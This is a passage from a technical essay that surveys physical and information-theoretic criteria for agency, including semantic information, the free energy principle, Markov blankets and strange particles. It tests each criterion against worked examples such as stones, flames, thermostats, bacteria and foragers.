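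When a reader asked whether a cyclone is goal-directed, he replied that people can project a goal onto it, but that it has no sense of its own agency because it is not a minimally dissipative system with a hierarchical structure. He didn't calculate the cyclone's minimum dissipation, and the requirement of a predictive hierarchy would exclude it whatever its dissipation.

Another reader offered a harder case, in which a rock bounces elastically off one of two orbiting planets. The new orbit contains information about the rock, but nothing has dissipated. He accepted that the planets would technically count as an inferential agent in an environment that contained only such rocks. To exclude them in general, he required minimal dissipation for all the inputs a system might meet while maintaining its overall state. This makes the proposal more demanding, but two ideal planets still dissipate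 nothing, no matter which elastic rock hits them.

The brain may fail the condition. In a discussion with Brisendine and other readers, he said he uses the theoretical minimum dissipation in place of the actual amount because he considers it a good approximation for these biological processes. A human brain uses about 20 watts. Even if each of $10^{15}$ synapses erased ten bits a second, the theoretical minimum would be only about 30 microwatts, so the brain would dissipate several hundred thousand times that amount.

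In *Function and Dissipation in Finite State Automata*, Ganesh (2019) later derived a condition for predictive inference that combines low dissipation with reliability and self-maintenance. He also associated adaptive learning with high dissipation, so his view is less one-sided than the essay's. Maes (2025) goes further, arguing that learning depends on strong dissipation, which gives a system access to aspects of its random motion that free energy doesn't control. His argument uses Landauer's result that heating the route between two states can change which one a system favours. If he is right, minimal dissipation is a poor guide to where learning occurs.

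### A machine that learns what its actions do

*Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism* (2023) defines a "causal agent" as a system that stays in a steady state far from equilibrium and has sensors, actuators and a learning machine. The world does work on the sensors, and the agent does work on the world through the actuators. A sensor therefore starts in a low-energy state and an actuator in a high-energy one. Feedback from both changes the learning machine's settings until the machine can predict what will follow an action. The paper identifies causal relations with these learned settings.

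Its simplest example is a source that fires particles at a hill. Low-energy particles roll back, and high-energy particles go over the top and never return. The source starts by firing both kinds equally often. Whenever a particle fails to return, the source reduces the probability of firing a high-energy particle, $p_+$, by a fraction $\lambda$. After $N$ losses,

$$p_+ = \tfrac12(1-\lambda)^N \approx \tfrac12 e^{-\lambda N}.$$

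With $\lambda = 0.1$, ten losses reduce $p_+$ to 17 per cent and thirty reduce it to 2 per cent. Learning slows because losses become rarer. The first ten losses take about 34 shots on average, and all thirty take about 400.

In this example, the source learns that low-energy particles come back, and wastes less energy as a result. But the feedback rule, which the paper supplies, determines what the source learns. With the opposite rule, the source would learn to throw away all its high-energy particles and would obey thermodynamics equally well.

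The definition still correctly excludes a flame or a stone, which has no learning machine, and an ordinary thermostat, which has a sensor and an actuator but learns nothing. The bacterium is a less certain case. It has receptors, motors and a short chemical memory of recent sugar levels, but this memory doesn't obviously record the effects of the bacterium's own actions, so a strict reader would have to exclude it.

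### Information that keeps a system going

The accounts so far measure information regardless of whether it matters to the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to identify the information that does. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue to exist.

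They need a number for how well a system continues to exist, which they call its viability. Their choice is the negative of its entropy after a time $\tau$:

$$V = -S(X_\tau) = \sum_x p(x_\tau)\log_2 p(x_\tau).$$

Low entropy is necessary for survival because only a tiny share of a living thing's possible states are living ones. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms is a living bacterium. Suppose a simpler system has $2^{100}$ states, of which $2^{10}$ are viable. If its entropy is 55 bits, it can be viable at most about half the time.

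Low entropy doesn't guarantee viability, though. A system could reliably end up in one particular dead state, or turn from a human into a rhinoceros, without losing viability by this measure. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider alternatives, such as the probability of being in a viable state, but using that probability requires someone to list the viable states.

To find out whether information matters, they scramble it. The system, $X$, and its environment, $Y$, begin with some joint distribution $p(x_0,y_0)$. Scrambling replaces this with $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$, so that the same systems and environments occur equally often but no longer match. The ordinary dynamics then run for a time $\tau$ in both cases. The value of the information is the viability that scrambling costs:

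$$\Delta V = S_{\text{scrambled}}(X_\tau) - S_{\text{actual}}(X_\tau).$$

This improves on the baselines used for rare-valid lift because it removes only the system's correlations with the environment and leaves the system itself intact.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the idea with birds that remember where they hid food in a forest. If we move the birds to random places in other forests, many will starve within a year, so their information has a high value. Rocks moved between fields crumble no faster than before, and hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean are in much the same condition an hour later. The information of rocks and hurricanes therefore has little value, although a hurricane is far from equilibrium.

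Most of a system's information may be useless. Suppose food is in one of two places, and an animal knows which but also has 1,000 bits of information that don't affect its survival. To separate the useful bit from the rest, Kolchinsky and Wolpert partially scramble the information by grouping environmental states so that the system can't distinguish between states in the same group. They look for the grouping that removes the most information without changing viability. The amount of information that remains is the amount of semantic information. Its share of the total is the semantic efficiency, which is 1/1,001 for this animal.

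The same method works for information that a system acquires as it goes along. In that case, they scramble the transfer entropy,

$$I(Y_t;X_{t+1}\mid X_t),$$

which measures how much the environment's present state tells us about the system's next state beyond what its present state already does. A bacterium following sugar uses this kind of information, which they call observed semantic information.

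### The food-seeking model

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places. One unit of food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent knows where the food is and walks toward it, eating as soon as it is within one place of it. If the agent goes five time steps without eating, it dies.

The agent begins with $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits of information. It can already reach food in any of the three middle places, so it doesn't need to tell those apart. The useful information distinguishes only the left end, the middle three and the right end, which have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The entropy of that distribution is 1.37 bits, so the semantic efficiency is $1.37/2.32$, or about 0.6.

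After five steps, the value of the information is 22.1 bits, which comes mainly from the deaths that occur when we scramble the agent's information. The agent still finds food in the middle three places, but when the food is at one end, three of the five possible beliefs lead the agent to miss it. The chance of death is $2/5 \times 3/5 = 24$ per cent. Being dead has 100 bits of entropy in the model, so these deaths contribute about 24 bits. Smaller changes in the entropy of the living agents account for the difference.

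Dividing the value by the initial information gives what Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the thermodynamic multiplier, 9.5 in this case. It compares the benefit of information with the minimum energy needed to acquire it. The multiplier can be enormous when the reward is large. Suppose a hamburger with a million joules of free energy is in one of two places. Acquiring the one bit that tells a system which place takes at least $2.8\times10^{-21}$ joules, and saves half a million joules on average.

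They also ran the model with an agent that walks away from where it believes the food is. Its semantic information is still 1.37 bits, but the value is $-13.7$ bits, because the agent would live longer with false beliefs. Semantic information thus measures the amount of information that affects survival, whether that information helps or harms.

The results depend on the modeller's choices. If death added 1,000 bits of entropy instead of 100, the value of the information would be roughly ten times as high, although the agent would behave exactly the same. The timescale also matters. The model has only one unit of food, so after 20 steps practically every agent is dead and the information has almost no value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recommend choosing a timescale relevant to the system, and suggest anything from a tenth of a second to a century for humans.

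### How much noise can a forager tolerate?

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the theory to a more lifelike forager in *Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents*. The forager uses a sensor to find scattered resources, and its viability is its expected lifetime. They added noise to the sensor instead of scrambling the forager's starting information. Noise made little difference to the forager's lifetime up to a level they call the semantic threshold, beyond which its lifetime fell sharply.

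A simple example shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose an animal comes to 1,000 forks, each with food on one side, and starves if it chooses wrongly five times in a row. If its sensor is always right, it gets 1 bit at each fork and survives. If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the animal gets only 0.53 bits per fork but still has a 99 per cent chance of surviving all 1,000. If the sensor is wrong 30 per cent of the time, it gets 0.12 bits per fork and its chance of surviving falls to 18 per cent. Without any information, it almost certainly starves.

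The forager can lose nearly half its information with little effect. The threshold is useful because it measures how much accuracy a forager needs rather than how much it has. But Sowinski and colleagues started with a forager that had a sensor and a way of moving, so their study didn't test whether the theory could be used to distinguish an agent from other things.

### Can the measure find agents by itself?

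Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that the more semantic information a system has, the more it qualifies as an autonomous agent. One could then search a physical description for agents by trying different boundaries, timescales and initial distributions, and keeping those that maximize a measure of semantic information. The search would determine these features, instead of the modeller choosing them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open whether to maximize the amount of semantic information, its value or the thermodynamic multiplier.

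The search has trouble with stones, although rocks posed no problem in the original example. Suppose half of a set of places are dry and contain salt crystals, and the other half are wet and contain quartz grains. The type of grain gives 1 bit of information about the place. If we swap the grains at random, a quarter of them will be salt crystals that dissolve in wet places. If dissolving adds 100 bits of entropy, as death did for the food-seeking agent, the value of the information is 25.5 bits. The semantic efficiency is 1 and the multiplier is 25.5.

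The grains therefore score higher than the food-seeking agent on value, efficiency and the multiplier, and lower only on the amount of semantic information. They survive better where they are, but they don't sense or respond to water. A search over initial distributions would tend to find arrangements like this one, because it looks for the distribution in which a system's state best matches its environment.

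Kolchinsky and Wolpert could correctly reply that observed semantic information excludes the grains, which acquire no new information about their surroundings, but this measure doesn't exclude fire.

### Flames, thermostats and agents that don't aim to survive

A candle flame burns as well as before if we move it to another candle, so by the reasoning about hurricanes its information has little value. But if we move it to a random spot in the room, it will probably go out. The value of its information therefore depends on whether the initial distribution includes places without a wick.

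A grass fire is a more serious problem because it keeps acquiring information. Suppose at every step there is dry grass on one side of the fire and bare ground on the other. The fire spreads to the grass, so its next position contains 1 bit of new information about the environment. If we scramble this dependence, the fire moves toward bare ground half the time and goes out. All the observed information is necessary for the fire to continue, as it would be for an animal following food.

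One could object that this intervention is unphysical. Biologists can disable a bacterium's sugar receptors and leave the rest of the cell working, but nobody can stop a fire from responding to grass without changing how grass burns. This difference seems important, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure doesn't use it, because they deliberately avoid dividing a system into sensors and effectors. They regard this as an advantage, since such parts can be hard to identify. The definition in *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism* does require these parts, so it excludes the fire.

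The value of a thermostat's temperature readings depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is only the thermostat, the readings have no value, because the device will stay intact for years whether or not they are accurate. If the system also includes the heater and the air in the room, the readings help keep its entropy low. Suppose accurate readings keep the room within a range of 1 degree, and scrambled readings let it vary evenly over 16 degrees. The value of the readings is then $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. In this case, one part of the system has information about another, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention as a possible extension of their theory.

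Agents with goals other than survival raise a different problem. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so accurate information about an intruder shortens a guard bee's life and has negative value, like the information of the agent that walks away from food. The value becomes positive if we take the colony as the system, but the individual bee finds and attacks the intruder. If we use the amount of semantic information instead of its value, the bee counts as an agent because the information affects its survival.

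This solution doesn't help with a chess computer. Scrambling its information about the board would ruin its play without damaging the machine, so both the value and the amount are zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that an agent must keep existing to pursue almost any goal over time, which makes viability a minimal part of nearly every goal. A broken computer can't win, but that doesn't make its information about the board relevant to its survival. The measure detects only information used for the goal set by the viability function. They acknowledge that the scientist chooses this function, but point out that it applies to any physical system, unlike most utility functions, and might eventually be derived from the system's dynamics.

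Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, define meaning by prediction instead of survival. Their agent builds the smallest model that predicts its environment as well as possible, and an observation's meaning comes from what the agent can infer from it about the future. So a move can mean something to a chess computer even if the computer's survival doesn't depend on it. But they have so far considered only agents that observe and never act, so a weather station that forecasts rain could also qualify as an agent.

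## The free energy principle applied to paths

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed over the past two decades, connects survival with prediction. Anything that lasts keeps to a narrow range of states, and under certain conditions one can describe it as if it were inferring what lies outside it. Friston and others have since rewritten the principle for whole paths and used it to distinguish agents from other things.

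### Blankets, surprisal and inference

Friston divides the world into four sets of states. In a single cell, the internal states are those of the cell's interior, the sensory states are those of its surface, and the active states include those of the protein filaments beneath the surface. Everything else is external. Each state changes through a systematic part, called its flow, and random fluctuations. If $e$, $s$, $a$ and $i$ stand for the external, sensory, active and internal states, the flows may depend only on the following:

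$$f_e(e,s,a), \quad f_s(e,s,a), \quad f_a(s,a,i), \quad f_i(s,a,i).$$

Internal and external states affect each other only through the sensory and active states. These form a Markov blanket if, once they are known, the external states provide no further information about the internal ones.

Suppose sugar is equally likely to be ahead of a bacterium or behind it. The bacterium's receptors indicate the correct direction 90 per cent of the time, and its internal chemistry copies the receptors correctly 90 per cent of the time. The chemistry then indicates the correct direction 82 per cent of the time. But someone who knows the state of the receptors learns nothing more about the sugar from the chemistry, so the receptors act as a blanket.

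The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability. For the biased bead, ten steps to the right have a surprisal of 4.15 bits and ten to the left have 20 bits. A system that lasts spends most of its time in states with low surprisal, because low surprisal means high probability.

Variational free energy combines surprisal with the error in a belief. If $q(e)$ is a belief about the external state and $s$ is a sensory reading, then

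$$F = D\big(q(e)\,\|\,p(e\mid s)\big) - \log_2 p(s).$$

The relative entropy can't be negative, so $F$ is never less than the surprisal of the reading. When the bacterium's receptors indicate sugar ahead, the surprisal is 1 bit and the correct probability that sugar is ahead is 0.9. If the internal chemistry encodes a probability of 0.5, $F$ is 1.74 bits. If it encodes 0.9, $F$ falls to 1 bit. Lowering $F$ by changing the belief is therefore the same as Bayesian inference. A system can also lower $F$ by acting so that it gets less surprising readings, and Friston calls the combination "active inference". $F$ is measured in bits, so it is a different quantity from thermodynamic free energy.

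The principle doesn't require a bacterium to do any calculations. For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If different blanket states have different most likely internal states, an observer can pair each of these internal states with a distribution and say that the internal state encodes a belief. The pairing exists whether or not anything in the system uses it.

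### Paths of least action

Many versions of the principle use the probabilities of states and assume that the system has a steady state. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, use the probabilities of paths, which removes that assumption. Let $x$ change at the rate $f(x)$ plus random fluctuations of strength $\Gamma$. Leaving out terms that are constant when the flow is constant, the Lagrangian is

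$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(\dot x - f(x))^2}{4\Gamma},$$

where $\dot x$ is the actual rate of change. Adding up $\mathcal{L}$ along a path gives the path's action, which is its surprisal apart from a constant. The path of least action follows the flow exactly and is the most likely one.

For example, a bead about a micrometre across drifts through water at 1 micrometre per second, with a diffusion constant of 0.5 square micrometres per second. A path that moves at 3 micrometres per second for one second has an action of $2^2/(4\times0.5) = 2$, so it is about 7 times less likely than the path that moves at the drift speed. A bead a hundred times as wide has a diffusion constant a hundred times smaller. At the same drift speed, the faster path then has an action of 200 and is about $10^{87}$ times less likely, which is why large objects stay very close to their paths of least action.

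The main result, a lemma, is that the most likely internal path, given the blanket path, minimises the free energy of a belief about the external path. To prove this, Friston and colleagues define the belief that goes with the most likely internal path as the correct conditional distribution. The relative entropy in $F$ is then zero, so $F$ equals the surprisal, which is lowest for the most likely path by definition. They conjecture that different blanket paths lead to different internal paths, because maps between such large spaces typically have this property.

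### From inert particles to strange ones

Friston and colleagues use the word "particle" for anything with a blanket and internal states that can encode beliefs in this way. A particle can be as large as a person. They then define narrower kinds of particle.

An inert particle has no active states, so nothing inside it can affect the outside. Nobody outside could find out whether its internal states minimise free energy. The example given is the interior of a black hole. An active particle has active states, which its internal states can influence.

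A conservative particle is an active one whose states follow paths of least action because random fluctuations are negligible. The surprisal of a path of its active and internal states equals a quantity called expected free energy:

$$\text{expected free energy} = \text{expected cost} - \text{expected information gain}.$$

The cost is the surprisal of the resulting sensory path, and the information gain is how much that path reveals about the external path. The most likely behaviour therefore looks like an attempt to get familiar sensations and learn about the world. Friston and colleagues compare simple cases to a thermostat.

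A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states don't directly influence its internal states. Its actions are therefore hidden from its internal states, just as the outside world is, and the internal states can encode beliefs about both. Friston and colleagues attribute apparent agency to strange particles. Their example is a fish that an observer would describe as searching for food. In their reading, the fish's internal states encode the belief that it happens to move through the water in a way that brings food to its mouth, and its actions make this belief come true.

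Simulations illustrate the idea. In one, a simulated arm writes letters because its internal states predict the sensations of writing and its joints move to eliminate the prediction errors. In another, an agent looks at a picture of a face that could be upright, inverted or rotated. It makes eight eye movements, each to the place where it expects to learn most, and tends not to look straight back at the previous place. The modellers supplied the predictions in the first case and the three hypotheses in the second, so the simulations show how to build such a system but not how to identify one.

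### The condition that excludes a stone

A large stone lying in the sun is an active, conservative particle, if we grant the conjecture about internal paths. We can treat its outermost layer as sensory, the layer beneath as active and the core as internal. This fits the required pattern of flows, because the air and sunlight affect the sensory layer, the core affects the active layer, and the core and the air have no direct contact. The stone is also large enough for random fluctuations to be negligible. The core's temperature depends on the recent temperature of the surface, so we can read it as encoding a belief about the sunshine.

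The stone isn't a strange particle, because heat flows both ways between the core and the active layer. Its internal flow is $f_i(a,i)$, whereas a strange particle's internal flow must have the form

$$f_i(s,i), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial a} = 0.$$

In a strange particle, the interior must affect the active states without those states directly affecting it in return. A stone doesn't meet this condition, however we divide it into layers, because any layer that the core warms or cools also warms or cools the core.

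Some thermostats also meet this condition, such as one that turns up the heating in proportion to how cold the room is. The thermometer is sensory, the controller's setting is internal, the heater is active and the room is external. The controller affects the heater, but the heater affects the controller only by warming the room, which changes the thermometer's reading. If electrical noise is negligible, this thermostat is a strange particle. An ordinary on-off thermostat is a weaker example because its switch has the same setting at 15 degrees as at 16, so it can't encode the difference. Friston and colleagues accept that a thermostat can have a weak, even trivial, kind of sentient behaviour.

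A candle flame comes close to meeting the condition. Some of its heat radiates to the wax, and the wax releases more vapour, which feeds the flame. The flame is strange only if we can neglect the heat that returns to it directly from the surrounding gas.

The bacterium has a weaker claim than the thermostat. Its receptors affect its internal chemistry and its chemistry affects its motors, which is roughly the right arrangement. But it tumbles at random, so it doesn't follow a path of least action and isn't conservative. Friston and colleagues allow a path of least action to be interpreted as an average over many runs. For the bacterium, that average is a smooth drift toward the sugar and leaves out the tumbling that produces the drift. They also suggest treating fluctuations in a particle's sensory states as fast external states. If we did the same for fluctuations in the bacterium's motors,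 part of the cell's interior would count as its surroundings.

### Temporal depth

A related proposal ties agency to temporal depth, meaning how far into the past and future the model we attribute to a system extends. It builds on the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between individuals that act purposefully, such as a bird starting its migration, and historical processes that can't, such as evolution.

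The proposal contrasts a cooling cup of tea with the person who wants to drink it. How fast the tea cools depends only on the current temperature difference between the tea and the room. The drinker compares possible futures. She may add cold milk because she expects to burn her tongue otherwise, or take a small sip to find out how hot the tea is. On this view, a system is an agent in the full sense if its model includes the consequences of actions it might or might not take. A person meets this definition, but the weather, natural selection and a single cell do not.

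This criterion classifies the tea, the stone and the thermostat sensibly, and it could count a chess computer that compares possible moves as an agent. It excludes the bacterium, and some readers will accept that. But depth is a property of the model we attribute to the system, and more than one model can fit the same behaviour. For example, a physicist can find a planet's orbit by comparing the action of possible paths over a whole year, although the planet responds only to the gravity acting on it at each moment. Friston and colleagues mention a related result, the complete class theorem. In their summary, for any behaviour and any preferences there are some prior beliefs that make the behaviour optimal.

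The proposal also describes planning as non-Markovian and the cooling of the tea as Markovian. But this difference can come from what we choose to record, as it did for the molecular motor. If we record only the surface temperature of a thick mug, its cooling depends on how long ago someone filled it as well as on that temperature. We have to look inside a system for something that represents alternative futures to find out whether it plans. The proposal calls depth a measure but gives no way to calculate it from a path law.

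### Deriving action from physics

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, derive expected free energy from an assumption about physics. They begin with a path law for an agent and its environment, and note that the same description would fit a particle in a heat bath. To distinguish people from small particles, they restrict the theory to "precise" agents, whose paths the environment's path completely determines. They justify this by pointing out that classical mechanics applies at the scale of human behaviour.

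Now let $e$ be the path of the environment, $s$ the path of what the agent observes, and $a$ the path of the states it controls. Leaving out the agent's history, on which every term also depends, their formula is

$$-\log P(a) = \left\langle \log P(e\mid a) - \log P(e,s)\right\rangle,$$

where the average is over what would follow from $a$. They interpret $P(e,s\mid a)$ as the agent's predictions and $P(e,s)$ as its preferences. The right-hand side is the expected free energy, so actions with a low expected free energy are more likely.

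We can check the formula for a finite set of paths. The environmental path $e$ determines both $s$ and $a$, so $P(e,s)$ equals $P(e)$, and $P(e\mid a)$ equals $P(e)/P(a)$ for every $e$ that leads to $a$. Dividing $P(e\mid a)$ by $P(e,s)$ gives $1/P(a)$, and its logarithm is $-\log P(a)$.

The derivation also applies to a stone. Suppose the wind can follow four equally likely paths, and a stone on a ridge rolls left in one of them and right in the other three. Rolling left has an expected free energy of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and rolling right has $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.42$ bits. Under the formula, the stone counts as acting on its preferences, but these are only the probabilities of what happens. This is the triviality result with a probability distribution in place of a utility. The precision requirement doesn't exclude the stone, but it may exclude the bacterium.

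Da Costa and colleagues say they don't consider the agent's own representations. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the derivation can't show whether an agent has a model of the future, or how deep that model is.

The formula becomes more useful when a designer specifies the predictions and preferences separately. Expected free energy is then the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the relative entropy between the predicted and preferred external paths, and ambiguity is the expected uncertainty about observations once the external path is known. Suppose an agent prefers to end up with food 90 per cent of the time and has no preference between two rooms themselves. A dark room leads to food 90 per cent of the time, but two observations are equally likely there whether or not food is present. A lit room leads to food half the time, and the agent can see whether it is there. The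 dark room has a risk of zero and an ambiguity of 1 bit, while the lit room has a risk of 0.74 bits and no ambiguity. The agent chooses the lit room because its expected free energy is lower. Da Costa and colleagues compare such behaviour to looking for lost keys under a streetlight.

This is a testable prediction about an agent whose preferences we know. But it depends on ambiguity, which is zero for the precise agents in the derivation. Friston and colleagues likewise call the ambiguity term redundant for describing conservative particles. They keep it in applications so that simulated agents seek out unambiguous situations.

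### Errors and missing assumptions

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) used counterexamples to argue that steps in the principle's original derivation, which rewrite a system's equations of motion in terms of free energy, fail without further assumptions. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) replied that the counterexamples apply only to one way of writing the flow and don't violate the lemma's assumptions. It also restricted the principle to blankets that result from sparse coupling, in which many states don't directly influence one another, and acknowledged that early versions hadn't stated this restriction explicitly.

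Much of the dispute concerns solenoidal flow. The flow of a noisy system in a steady state has two parts. One part moves the system toward more probable states and offsets the spreading caused by noise. The other, solenoidal part moves it among equally probable states. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), an earlier and longer statement of the theory, required no solenoidal coupling between internal and external states, or between a particle's active and internal states and everything else. According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), the lemma seems to need an even stronger condition, with no solenoidal coupling between any of the four sets of states. Systems that violate this condition would spiral toward lower free energy instead of descending directly.

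Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how many systems meet these requirements. They studied weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest that can have both noise and a steady state away from equilibrium. Only a very narrow range of parameters gave both a Markov blanket and the required absence of solenoidal coupling. The systems that met both conditions lacked the asymmetries between perception and action expected in a living thing.

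A chain of three quantities shows how asymmetry can destroy a blanket. Let an external quantity $e$ drive a blanket quantity $b$, which drives an internal quantity $i$:

$$\dot e = -e + \text{noise}, \qquad \dot b = -b + e + \text{noise}, \qquad \dot i = -i + b + \text{noise}.$$

The three noises are independent and equally strong. In the steady state, the correlation between $e$ and $i$ is 0.18. Their correlation across moments when $b$ has the same value would be zero if $b$ were a Markov blanket, but it is $-0.04$ because $i$ still reflects earlier values of $b$, which contain information about $e$ that the present value lacks.

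If neighbouring quantities instead influence each other equally in both directions, and weakly enough for the system to be stable, the correlation given $b$ is exactly zero. Heat conduction between equal layers of a stone at a uniform temperature is symmetric like this. In these examples, the state-based version of the principle fits the stone better than it fits a one-way sensor.

Aguilera and colleagues have a second objection, which applies even if a system has a blanket. The derivation replaces the actual change in a system's average state with the average flow over all systems that have the same blanket state. In the chain, the average flow of $i$ when $b = 1$ is $+0.42$, but a system with $b = 1$ and $i = 2$ has a flow of $-1$. Its history has put it in an unusual internal state, which the average leaves out. They compare this to saying that a population's actions maximise fitness on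 average, which tells us little about what one organism will do.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that the theory's account of average flows was ambiguous but thought that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted the relation between surprisal and free energy. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) derived the conditions under which sparse coupling produces a blanket in both linear and nonlinear systems. It suggested that these conditions may often hold where interactions are short-range, as they are in many objects spread out in space. Blankets would then be more common, but they might not distinguish agents from stones, since conduction in a stone is also short-range.

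### Blankets in a model and in the world

Markov blankets came from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities. In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Suppose clouds cause rain, and either rain or a sprinkler can make the grass wet. The rain's blanket consists of the clouds, the grass and the sprinkler, even though the sprinkler is not part of the rain's physical boundary.

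*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) calls a blanket used this way, as a tool within a model, a Pearl blanket. It contrasts this with a Friston blanket, which is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. Pearl blankets have empirical support but can support few philosophical conclusions. Friston blankets could support such conclusions but require strong theoretical assumptions. Baltieri (2021), one of the paper's co-authors, writes that conclusions about what exists require metaphysical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply.

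The distinction matters for a criterion of agency because the modeller chooses the variables. Whether the stone has sensory and active layers depends on how we divide it. If we used a single surface layer, both the air and the core would influence it directly, so it could be neither sensory nor active.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that one shouldn't use a modelling tool to draw conclusions about reality, but they see a continuum between the two interpretations rather than a sharp division. This is plausible, since a cell membrane is a better candidate for a real boundary than a line drawn through a stone. Placing a given blanket on the continuum would still take further argument.

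### What a path version repairs

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts the mathematics of Aguilera and colleagues but argues that it doesn't invalidate the principle. He conjectures that a version based on paths would avoid the problems. It would define a thing as something whose path is independent of the environment's path, given the boundary, and would need no condition on solenoidal flow.

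The chain of three quantities supports him on the blanket. The surprisal of a path in the chain is a sum of squared noises, with one term in $e$ alone, one in $b$ and $e$, and one in $i$ and $b$. Because no term contains both $e$ and $i$, the probability splits into one factor for $e$ and another for $i$ once we know the whole path of $b$. If the starting values of $e$ and $i$ are also independent given the start of $b$, the correlation between them is exactly zero. When we used only the present value of $b$, its earlier values left $e$ and $i$ correlated, but the blanket now includes those earlier values.

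Paths also help with the second objection, because a path has a starting point. If $i$ starts at 2 while $b$ stays at 1, the most likely path of $i$ falls toward 1, as it should. But we can get that path directly from the equation of motion, and calling its surprisal "free energy" doesn't improve the prediction. Sakthivadivel himself says the principle offers little insight into linear systems, which on average settle to a fixed point. He expects it to be most informative about nonlinear or chaotic ones.

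The repair makes the principle more general. A one-way sensor now has a blanket, and the stone still has one. Almost anything with sparse coupling and independent noise will have one too.

### Does the principle cover everything?

*Remarks on the mathematics of the free energy principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2025), a set of slides from an October 2025 talk, shows that we can write any nonequilibrium process as if it were performing Bayesian inference about the causes of its sensations, provided that it has a Markov blanket and stays on an attractor, a set of states to which it keeps returning. Sakthivadivel interprets this modestly, to mean that a system that mostly does what a modeller expects can be surprising only to a limited extent. An observable stone must spend its time in stone-like states, just as a control system must stay near its set point. Anything that exists encodes some information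 about its environment, because the environment must allow it to exist.

The slides extend this to paths by replacing free energy with free action, which is free energy added up over time. Maximising path entropy under suitable constraints gives a matching description, as in Maximum Caliber. Sakthivadivel recommends the method because complex systems are hard to understand through their interactions, and studying their free energy may be easier. He suggests asking what the principle can do for nonequilibrium physics, which is a different aim from identifying agents.

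The charge that the principle covers everything is therefore largely correct about agency. If a stone minimises free energy, minimising free energy is no evidence of agency. Friston and colleagues can reply that they never claimed it was. They present the principle as a method for describing behaviour, repeatedly say that particles only "look as if" they make inferences, and ascribe agency only to strange particles. They also argue that their classification avoids panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, because they make no claims about the minds of inert particles. Advocates of temporal depth likewise say that a process can minimise free energy without having an agent's goals. *Active Inference* (2026), which is about AI systems, lists intentionality, rationality and explainability as criteria for agency and uses active inference models to express them.

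This defence is fair, because the principle of least action applies to both planets and balls, and it isn't considered flawed for not distinguishing them. But if the free energy principle doesn't distinguish agents from other systems, the added conditions have to, and we can state those conditions without it. The condition for strange particles concerns which parts of a system directly influence which others. We could use a wiring diagram to check whether a thermostat meets it, without calculating a free energy.

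An observer who stays outside the system can't make that check. Friston and colleagues say that only the blanket is observable and the internal states are inaccessible by construction, unless someone breaches the blanket, as neuroscientists do when they open a brain. The observer may be unable to tell from the blanket's paths alone whether the active states influence the internal states directly or only through the sensory states.

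## Systems with the same paths but different mechanisms

It is hard to infer a system's wiring from its outward paths, and this problem extends well beyond the free energy principle. If two systems have the same path law, every quantity we calculate from that law is the same for both, however different they are inside.

### One path law, two beads

The bead on the slope steps right three times in four because a constant force does $1.1\,kT$ of work on it per step. A bead on level ground can do the same with the help of a controller. At each tick, the controller releases the bead, lets the water molecules knock it one place to either side, and looks. If the bead has gone right, the controller locks it there with barriers. If it has gone left, the controller lets the molecules knock it back and forth between the same two places for a while, then locks it wherever it is without looking again.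 The probability of a step to the right is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\times\tfrac12 = \tfrac34.$$

Each tick is independent of the ones before, so every path is exactly as probable as on the slope. The two beads therefore have the same path entropy, the same relative entropy from the fair bead and the same lift. The utility attributed to one bead under the triviality result also fits the other. We cannot use any quantity calculated from the path probabilities to distinguish a slope from a device that measures and acts.

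Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject purely behavioural tests for a similar reason. They argue that if we infer agency only from behaviour, we define agency as behaviour, and a good mimic counts as an agent. Behaviour can also hide a capacity. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, but would probably have won with different ones.

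### Recording the controller and the heat

A physicist can reply that the two beads look alike only because we left out the controller's memory, which is physical and so belongs in the configuration space. Suppose we record each of the controller's measurements along with the bead's next step. The bead always steps right after a measurement finds it on the right, and is equally likely to step either way after a measurement finds it on the left. The controller's record therefore provides 0.31 bits of information about each step, while the slope has no such record.

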